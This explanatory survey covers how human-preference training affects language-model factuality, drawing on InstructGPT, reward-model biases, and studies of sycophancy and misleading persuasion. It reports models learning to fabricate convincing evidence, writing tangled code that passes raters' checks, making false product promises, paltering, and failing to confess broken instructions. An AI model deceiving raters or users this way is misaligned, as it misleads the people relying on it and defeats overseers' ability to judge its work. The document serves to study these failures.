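Human feedback can penalize guesses that training by imitation does not. Whether it makes a model more factual depends on what raters notice and how much of that is reflected in the score developers derive from their choices. The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method in detail.

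### From rankings to a reward

About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI called labelers, wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. For each of 33,000 prompts, the labelers then ranked four to nine answers, most of them written by fine-tuned models. Ranking *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

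The reward model reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training minimizes

loss = −[2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] · E[log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))],

where *y*_w is the answer that the labeler ranked higher, *y*_l is the lower one, and E is an average over the data. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns a gap in reward into a predicted share of raters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the first answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only gaps matter, since adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the labelers' own example answers.

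In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answers new prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts it to raise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π_RL(*y*|*x*) / π_SFT(*y*|*x*))].

Here π_RL is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π_SFT is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The second part, called a KL penalty, lowers the reward for answers that have become more likely than they were under the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so making an answer 100 times more likely lowers its reward by 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09. For the main version of InstructGPT, OpenAI added a third term that rewards predicting ordinary pretraining text, because scores on some standard language tests had dropped.

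The penalty discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, but it contains no information about truth. If the starting model invents birthdays, the penalty favors continuing to invent them. It also does little to limit the effect of small preferences. Without the pretraining term, the model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*/β). At β = 0.02, a reward lead of 0.1, which corresponds to raters splitting 52.5% to 47.5%, multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e^5, or about 148. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a slight, consistent preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

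### Where truth enters and where it drops out

Human preference ratings reward factual accuracy when a labeler notices an error and ranks the answer lower. The reward model can then learn to recognize such errors, and reinforcement learning makes them rarer.

The more errors raters miss, the less sure a model needs to be before answering scores better than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, an error that the rater catches earns −1, and an error that the rater misses earns 1. If raters catch a share *c* of errors, a wrong answer earns 1 − 2*c* on average, and the model gains by answering when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/(2*c*). This threshold is 50% if raters catch every error and 33% if they catch three in four. If they catch half, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

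OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. This avoids uninformed ratings, but it leaves the reward model to extrapolate on the subjects where errors are hardest to see. To save money, OpenAI had a single labeler judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second labeler to catch an error the first one missed. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

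Rankings also don't record how serious an error is. An invented drug dose and a clumsy sentence can each put an answer in second place. Over many comparisons, the reward gap between two answers grows with how consistently people prefer one of them, so a small fault that everyone sees can lower the reward more than a dangerous error that few people spot. OpenAI had labelers record whether answers contained hallucinations, but the reward model's loss doesn't include those labels.

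The instructions given to labelers also mattered. When collecting ratings to train its reward model, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues put it. They explained that doing the same in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

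### Two opposite movements in InstructGPT

InstructGPT did become more truthful by OpenAI's measures. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, labelers found invented material in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. The announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also gave figures for the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, pooled across three model sizes:

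| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented material on source-bound tasks (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The announcement reports that InstructGPT invented information at a rate of 17% rather than 21%, perhaps because it pools different versions of the model. Either figure is more than double the 8% for fine-tuning by imitation alone. Imitation reduced invention by about four-fifths on these tasks, and preference training reversed part of that reduction. Imitation's success here fits Goldberg's exception for summaries of a supplied text.

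The later rise has at least two plausible explanations. Labelers who put helpfulness first may have preferred summaries with extra detail, whether or not the source contained it. The answers may also have become longer, which would raise the rate because a single invention is enough to flag a whole answer. If each sentence had a 2% chance of containing an invention, labelers would flag 8% of four-sentence answers and 17% of nine-sentence answers. The table doesn't adjust for length, so it can't show whether the model invented more per sentence. Either way, users would have seen more answers containing an invention.

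On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, preference training accounts for the whole gain. Ouyang and colleagues also published results for the largest models, as judged by other models trained for the purpose. These make it possible to check whether the gain came from saying less:

| Model with 175 billion parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
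|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| SFT only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning on examples made the model look much more truthful, but nearly all of the improvement came from uninformative answers. Preference training raised the share of useful true answers from 27% to 69%, a real reduction in falsehood on this test. Raters could be expected to do well here, since an educated rater can recognize a popular myth. The result is weak evidence that preference training reduces errors about obscure dates or citations.

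Preference training did not teach models to abstain reliably. OpenAI tested this by instructing models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. In a version of InstructGPT trained without the pretraining term, the instruction reduced false answers from about 25% to 6% and useful true answers from 75% to 59%. In InstructGPT itself, false answers rose from 29% to 39%, and useful true answers fell from 69% to 32%.

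The models also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. The model could also hedge and fabricate in the same answer. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said the answer was unclear and then described what "some experts believe."

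### A study with the opposite result

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that training models on human preferences lowered their TruthfulQA accuracy by 25% on average. This drop is apparently relative, so a score of 40% would become 30%. The researchers trained four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied either PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

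Most of that fall came from the fine-tuning step, and fine-tuning alone brought no gain in OpenAI's pooled TruthfulQA scores either. This narrows the conflict between the studies to the preference step, which nearly doubled OpenAI's score but did not reverse the fall in the other study.

The training data could explain why models of about 7 billion parameters got worse in the other study. A language model wrote the answers in Anthropic's dataset, and a model that imitates them can pick up their errors, whereas OpenAI's labelers wrote the example answers for InstructGPT. Model size doesn't explain the decline. Although the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, InstructGPT with 6 billion parameters gave truthful and informative answers 46% of the time, against GPT-3's 19%.

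The test format also differed. OpenAI's models wrote their own answers, while Li and colleagues asked theirs to repeat the correct one of four or five options, which partly tests copying. In an example they published, the model writes the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

Even with written answers, the choice of grader can reverse the result. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) scored TruthfulQA answers with two measures of word overlap. After preference training, the same model's score fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on one measure and rose from 0.20 to 0.54 on the other, a disagreement the paper attributed to longer answers. The conflict remains unresolved because nobody has varied the data while holding the model and the format fixed, but data and format are more likely explanations than model size.

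### Confidence after preference training

Preference training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 measurements compare only the base model and the finished one, so they can't show which later training step made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the steps for one small family of models. It groups a model's answers by meaning and uses their spread to measure the model's confidence. The base Mistral-7B model and a version fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than a version that went through both fine-tuning and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

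This is unsurprising given the two training objectives. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, with a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them 70% and 30% of the time. The reward is highest when the model always gives the higher-scoring answer. If the likelier answer leads by 0.1 in reward and β is 0.02, the optimal model gives it 99.7% of the time. The model is then right about 70% of the time instead of 58%, but someone who judged its confidence from repeated samples would think it almost certain.

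With this kind of miscalibration, the model's spread of answers carries less information about whether it knows the answer. That makes abstention harder to teach, but it is not itself a rise in fabrication. Some information remains, as Kalai and colleagues showed by asking GPT-5 each question twice and catching many of its errors.

### Longer answers and more false claims

Raters and general-purpose reward models have often favoured longer answers. In the main experiment in *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues measured how this preference affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then used DPO to make it follow instructions better. The fine-tuned model, not human raters, judged which of its answers were better, so the experiment tests a general helpfulness reward rather than human preference directly.

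In an automatic comparison, the new model beat the old one 73% of the time. Its biographies were 22% longer, and its answers to two sets of factual requests were more than 60% longer. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows what the additional text contained.

| | Extra correct claims per answer | Extra false claims per answer | False share of the extra claims | Average claim precision |
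|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 3.5 | 8.2 | 70% | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca Fact (general requests) | 6.2 | 5.6 | 47% | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA (knowledge-heavy requests) | 6.9 | 1.0 | 13% | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The number of false claims increased on all three tests, which supports the warning by Lin and colleagues that standard training can encourage hallucination. A reward for detail does the most harm where the model has little accurate detail to add. On biographies, 56% of the existing claims were false, and the added claims were false even more often. On the general requests, the added claims were more accurate than the existing ones, so precision rose.

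A smaller experiment in the same study shows a problem that better raters wouldn't solve. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. Precision was 55% with the documents and 39% without them. They then trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents, which amounts to preferring the more accurate text. After this training, the model's precision without documents fell from 36% to 24%, and its false claims rose from 24 to 35 per biography. The preferred biographies contained details that the model couldn't have supplied without the documents, so it apparently learned to write details even when it had no basis for them. Schulman's objection to imitation therefore also applies to training on comparisons.

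Lin and colleagues proposed choosing factual training pairs from the model's own answers, but a reward aimed at factuality can have the same weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several such rewards actually give higher scores for length, format or brevity.

The length bias has reversed in some newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy version of the right one. An older model from the OpenAssistant project favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A model trained on such a reward would be pushed to leave out both true and false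 claims.

### The cost of expressing doubt

If raters dislike expressions of uncertainty, human feedback works directly against epistemic pressure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this dislike in four public preference datasets. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic confidence was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters leaned towards plain statements.

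The difference is small, and raters could have been marking down errors rather than hedging, since people and models hedge more when they are wrong. But the OpenAssistant reward model, trained on these datasets, scored hedged replies far lower than plain ones when Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies phrased in different ways. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores are read as log odds, as in the InstructGPT loss, the gap between plain and hedged replies implies that more than 99% of raters would choose the plain one, a much stronger preference than the raters actually showed.

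Readers take a reply as confident when its wording expresses neither certainty nor doubt. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants relied on such plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that declared certainty. They relied on hedged replies about 10% of the time. Training with a reward that discourages hedges can therefore turn a guess that the model had marked as uncertain into a fabrication, even if the answer stays the same.

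Fein and colleagues removed the main doubt about the earlier evidence by testing the same answer with two openings, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model would score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading public ranking, scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer cut the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

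Fein and colleagues reduced this bias fairly easily by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removing it. Afterwards, the models scored a plain answer higher when they could identify the right answer, and a hedged one higher when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a best-of-four test, stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the corrected reward, so the experiment doesn't show that one would fabricate less.

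InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows that explicit instructions to labelers can reverse the bias against doubt. Factual training needs a reward that favours hedging on questions the model would get wrong and direct answers on the rest, which a general preference for or against hedging can't provide.

### How well current reward models recognize facts

An average of 70% on RewardBench 2 is far above the 25% expected from random choice, but the average also covers safety, reasoning and chat. A user's wrong suggestion can also lower accuracy. Fein and colleagues added one to questions on which a reward model had given the correct option its highest score, and the five models then favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single internal direction did not fix this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

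Several newer tests label answers by correctness rather than preference. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes two. PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers, from tasks with checkable results such as exam questions, mathematics and code. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify which of two answers is objectively correct. Good results on these tests would be more relevant to short answers and reasoning than to a long biography, where a reward model has to detect one false date among thirty claims.

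The factual part of *RewardBench 2* is closer to ordinary chatbot use. It includes some answers that models wrote normally and others from models told to insert subtle errors. *RewardBench 2* used GPT-4o to label the answers and discarded about 30% of the items because Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed about which answer was the most accurate. That filter probably removed many of the hardest cases. Even on the remaining items, reward models were better at spotting planted errors than errors that models had made on their own, which are the ones training needs to remove.

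## When training teaches a model to persuade its raters

If a rater approves every answer in which they notice no mistake, a model can earn more reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice.

### Approval can rise while accuracy stays flat

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong answers that raters catch. If raters approve everything else, then

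approval = 1 − *ec*.

Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and raters catch 60% of the errors, so they approve 70% of all answers. The table shows two ways training can raise approval to 80%.

| | Before training | Fewer errors | Better-hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Approval | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | 20 | 13 | 30 |

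Approval depends only on the product of *e* and *c*, so cutting the error rate by a third raises approval by the same ten points as cutting the catch rate by a third. A developer who tracked only approval could not tell the two resulting models apart, but the first gives users 13 unnoticed errors per hundred answers and the second gives them 30.

Whether training makes a model more accurate or more persuasive depends on which is easier. A model learns new facts slowly from a rater's yes-or-no judgments, but it can quickly learn to write tidier arguments. Training should therefore favor persuasion when the model lacks the information to be right, or when the rater lacks the time or information to check.

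### Raters with three minutes, or ten

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured all of these quantities with human raters. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average). The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and were trained first by imitation and then with PPO.

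The reading model had two versions of the reward. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument, and the other from a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

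They then hired 35 experienced readers to rate answers and 10 students with Python experience to rate programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the full passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written each answer or program.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
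|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reprints the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. About half of the reading answers were wrong both before and after training, so raters' greater willingness to accept wrong answers would by itself raise approval by about 12 points, which is more than the whole gain.

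The raters were as diligent after training as before, using the full three minutes on both reading models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But the answers changed. Before training, the reading model's argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, it stuck to one side and chose its evidence better. Both models fabricated evidence, but the trained model's fabrications were more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater gave them as a reason for agreeing.

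The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models did get more answers right, and the rate at which raters accepted their wrong answers rose much less. Since the reinforcement learning method was the same, this suggests that the cause was errors the reward failed to penalize.

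### A failed replication

The experiment had a problem that the paper did not mention. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found in the code that the reading model was given only a short opening piece of each story during training. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

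Neither model could tell which answer was right, so training could teach little except how to sound right. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward reading experiment but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and the written reasoning but cut the stories short again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full story.

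This casts serious doubt on the size of the original effect, though it covers one of the three settings and involved no human raters. Chandna and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which they defined narrowly as reward rising while accuracy falls. They found none, even with the shortened stories, but their definition excludes cases like the example above, where reward rises and accuracy stays the same. The programming result is less open to doubt, although roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that experiment without those limits.

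In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team said that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time can't check a long source either. The second point is partly convincing, but the people in the final test did have the passage, and a reader of the 2024 paper would not have guessed that the reward model lacked it.

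Together, the two studies support the claim that training on approval teaches a model to persuade if neither the model nor its grader has the information needed to answer correctly. They also support the claim that if both have it, being right can be the easier way to get reward, even from a general preference model. The lack of information is artificial when the question is about a story that would fit in the prompt, but it is ordinary when the question is about an obscure scientist, because the model has half-learned the facts and the rater has never heard of the person.

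### True but misleading

A model can also mislead without stating anything false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They look for four kinds:

- Empty rhetoric, or flowery language without content
- Paltering, or true statements chosen to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks
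- Weasel words, such as "studies suggest" or "may help", which avoid a firm claim
- Unverified claims, which assert something without evidence

"Fabrication" here refers only to unverified claims. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, so a response that palters would get full marks for claim precision.

Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks for some feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also sees a table of features, in which the entry for the cheapest product says that it has the feature, lacks it, or leaves the matter unspecified. A second model reads the assistant's reply and records what it claimed. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

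| What the table told the assistant | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The middle row directly measures how preference training pushed the assistant away from the truth instead of towards it. Before this training, the assistant usually told the customer that it didn't know. Afterwards, it said so about one time in ten and usually promised the feature instead. Llama-2-7B changed in almost the same way.

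All four kinds of misleading language became more common in the shop. Paltering rose by 58%, unverified claims by 56%, empty rhetoric by 40% and weasel words by 27%. Fabrication increased along with these subtler tricks. Paltering became the most harmful of the four, judged by how much worse purchases were when it appeared, and its estimated harm nearly doubled.

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave each option as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

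BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between those beliefs and the claims made to customers. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that the two are unrelated. After training it rose by about 0.29. The model's beliefs had changed much less than its willingness to report them, which suggests that the information needed for an honest answer was still there.

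No person supplied the preferences, although the paper refers to human feedback. The trained models came from the same group's earlier work, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and chose between two conversations. It chose before finding out what the product was like, when a false promise is most pleasing. The four categories are also hard to apply consistently. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the labels and matched the majority view of human readers 70 to 90% of the time, but those readers barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts of false product claims are much firmer evidence than the counts of rhetoric.

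The effect was also smaller outside the shop. The four kinds of language rose by 8 to 10% on 2,400 other advice scenarios and by 4 to 10% on political questions. *RLHS* reports that Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on a set of general hallucination tests before the shop training and 0.43 after it. Rewarding satisfaction hardly affected answers to ordinary factual questions, though it did severe damage where good news pleases the customer.

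People respond to such an assistant much as the simulated customer did. In a study with 200 participants, those who used the preference-trained assistant rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation. Once they learned whether their purchase had the feature they needed, the rating fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, includes a lot of harmless flattery, but it becomes a form of fabrication when the model endorses a false belief. Sycophancy can be much more common than this kind of fabrication. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 15%.

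Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes this worse. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake in a share *p* of its answers before training. Let *k* be the strength of the optimization (1/β in the InstructGPT objective), and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the averages of e^(*kr*) over agreeing and correcting answers, where *r* is the reward. The model that best satisfies the objective then agrees in a share

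*p m*₁ / (*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀).

Agreement rises if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀ and falls if it is smaller. Under weak optimization, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under strong optimization, a few very high-scoring answers can determine which kind does. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers get 0 and the remaining 1%, which are unusually charming, get 5. Corrections then have a far higher average reward. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, agreement falls slightly to 48% at *k* = 1 but jumps to 97% at *k* = 2. A light round of training could therefore look safe even if a heavier one with the same reward could go badly wrong.

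Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. An average over all prompts could therefore improve while false agreement increased on about a third of them.

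Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. The method also needs a detector for agreement, including implied agreement. They warn that a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, in which case training would reward satisfying the detector instead of the rater.

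The same tradeoff between accuracy and approval still appears in newer models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then challenged its answers to TruthfulQA questions over several turns. The model was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to agree. In separate studies with about 400 people, participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the openly sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. The participants were discussing policy and drafting emails, not rating the factual answers, and the differences came from prompts rather than training. Still, a developer who used those ratings as a reward would favor the less accurate assistant.

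### Giving raters more to work with

The obvious remedy is to help raters catch more errors. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached quotations from web pages to their answers, so a rater could compare a claim with its source without searching for it. GopherCite's quotations had to match the source word for word, which ruled out invented quotes like the ones in the open-access example.

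This removes the incentive to invent a quotation but leaves one to choose it misleadingly. The model still picks the passage, and a genuine sentence can be out of context, or the page it comes from can be wrong. Wen's readers had the entire passage in front of them and, after training with the general reward, accepted 70% of the wrong answers anyway. Some of those answers came with real extracts that did not support them. Sources help when the rater has time to read around the quotation. (Using software to check each claim goes further, because it takes the hurried reader out of the loop.)

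Another approach is to have a second model point out possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) tested this on computer code and found that the critic caught many bugs but also reported some that did not exist. Invented errors can lead raters to reject correct answers, which lowers the reward for being right. In the earlier example of the model with better-hidden errors, raters approve all of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so being right has an advantage of 40 percentage points. If a critic exposes half of the errors raters were missing, they approve only 30% of wrong answers. If it also leads them to reject 20% of correct answers, the advantage rises only to 50 points. If it leads them to reject 30%, the advantage is back to 40, and the critic has not improved the training reward even though raters catch far more errors.

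Once a critic is part of the reward, training favours errors that get past both the critic and the rater. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting raters has not tested that assistance on subtle, misleading errors, which are the kind this training would leave behind.

Replacing the human rater with an AI judge does not avoid the problem. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) had models answer questions and then presented them with rebuttals. The more reasoning a rebuttal contained, the more often the models gave in, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the rebuttals were of some use. But a judge swayed by longer arguments rewards a model for writing persuasively, just as a hurried human rater does.

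### Waiting for the outcome

The shopping experiments suggest having raters judge a conversation after they learn its outcome. In *RLHS*, the simulated customer chose a product, learned whether it met the requirement, and only then rated the conversation. People who later used an assistant trained this way gave it an immediate rating of 3.69, almost the same as the 3.74 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. After learning the outcome, they rated it 3.71, and their regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the other assistant. The model's score on the general hallucination tests also rose, from 0.44 to 0.50.

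Here the incentive to make false promises largely disappears, because the customer finds out they were false. False claims that discourage a purchase may persist, though. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so one who was wrongly told that a television lacked a feature would never know. The method also needs an outcome that can be revealed. A buyer can check whether a product has an OLED screen, but someone who reads an invented detail in a biography may never learn the truth.

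### Paying separately for a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method in which the model, after answering, receives a further instruction to report on what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did so, and what the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" that pays informants for turning themselves in and also lets them keep the proceeds.

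OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. Across all cases, including those in which it had nothing to confess, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in one case in ten, it would have failed to confess 44%.

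OpenAI also trained the model with a deliberately weak model judging both the answers and the confessions. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell, the same pattern as in Wen's experiment. The confessions, however, became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI attributes this to a true account with evidence being easier to produce than a consistent false one. That is plausible for a model that has just cheated on a word count, since the evidence is in the answer. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, so it is not yet known whether confessions would stay honest under much heavier training.

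Confessions don't remove the incentive to persuade the rater, and they aren't meant to. They add a second output with its own judge, which helps the user only if somebody reads the confession and acts on it. Developers can't deduct points from an answer whenever the model confesses, because that would train the model to stop confessing. The method is also weakest on the errors that matter most for factual accuracy. According to OpenAI, nearly all missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A model can report that it guessed a date, but it won't report an error if it learned the wrong date and is confident in it.

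## Rewards built from checking each claim

A human rater can't look up thirty facts in three minutes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Min and colleagues built FActScore, professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Training can require checking tens of thousands of answers, so researchers use software to check the claims and train models on the results.

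### From a long answer to a training signal

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A second language model splits each answer into atomic claims, such as "She was born in 1983".
3. A checker labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. A formula turns the labels into one score per answer, often claim precision.
5. The scores become preference pairs or a reward.

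To make preference pairs, researchers take two answers to the same prompt and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies of each of the 288 people in their training set, which gives 45 pairs per person and up to 12,960 in total. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO. Researchers usually collect the pairs once, so the pairs can come to contain errors that the model no longer makes. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the checker scores new answers throughout training.

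The checker then has to be fast. VeriScore, a popular checker, extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with web search results. This took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 GPUs for the checker alone. The work still grows with the number of claims. *EAVer* (Yu, 2026) points out that checking claims separately also repeats searches for the same evidence, and proposes a checker that groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds.

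### Four kinds of checker

Checks usually compare each claim with retrieved documents, such as Wikipedia articles or web pages. These documents can reveal a falsehood that a model repeats consistently, which the model's own confidence can't. But a true claim with no matching passage gets the same label as a false one.

Tian and colleagues also tried a check based on the model's own consistency. They had GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and sampled 20 answers from a base model. They tried two ways of scoring the claim. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the first gives 0.7, the share of the most common answer. The second gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the chance that a random answer is right if the model is well calibrated. Neither score depends on which answer the claim gives, so a biography that gives 1953 scores as well as one that gives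 1955. This trains a model to write about subjects on which its answers agree.
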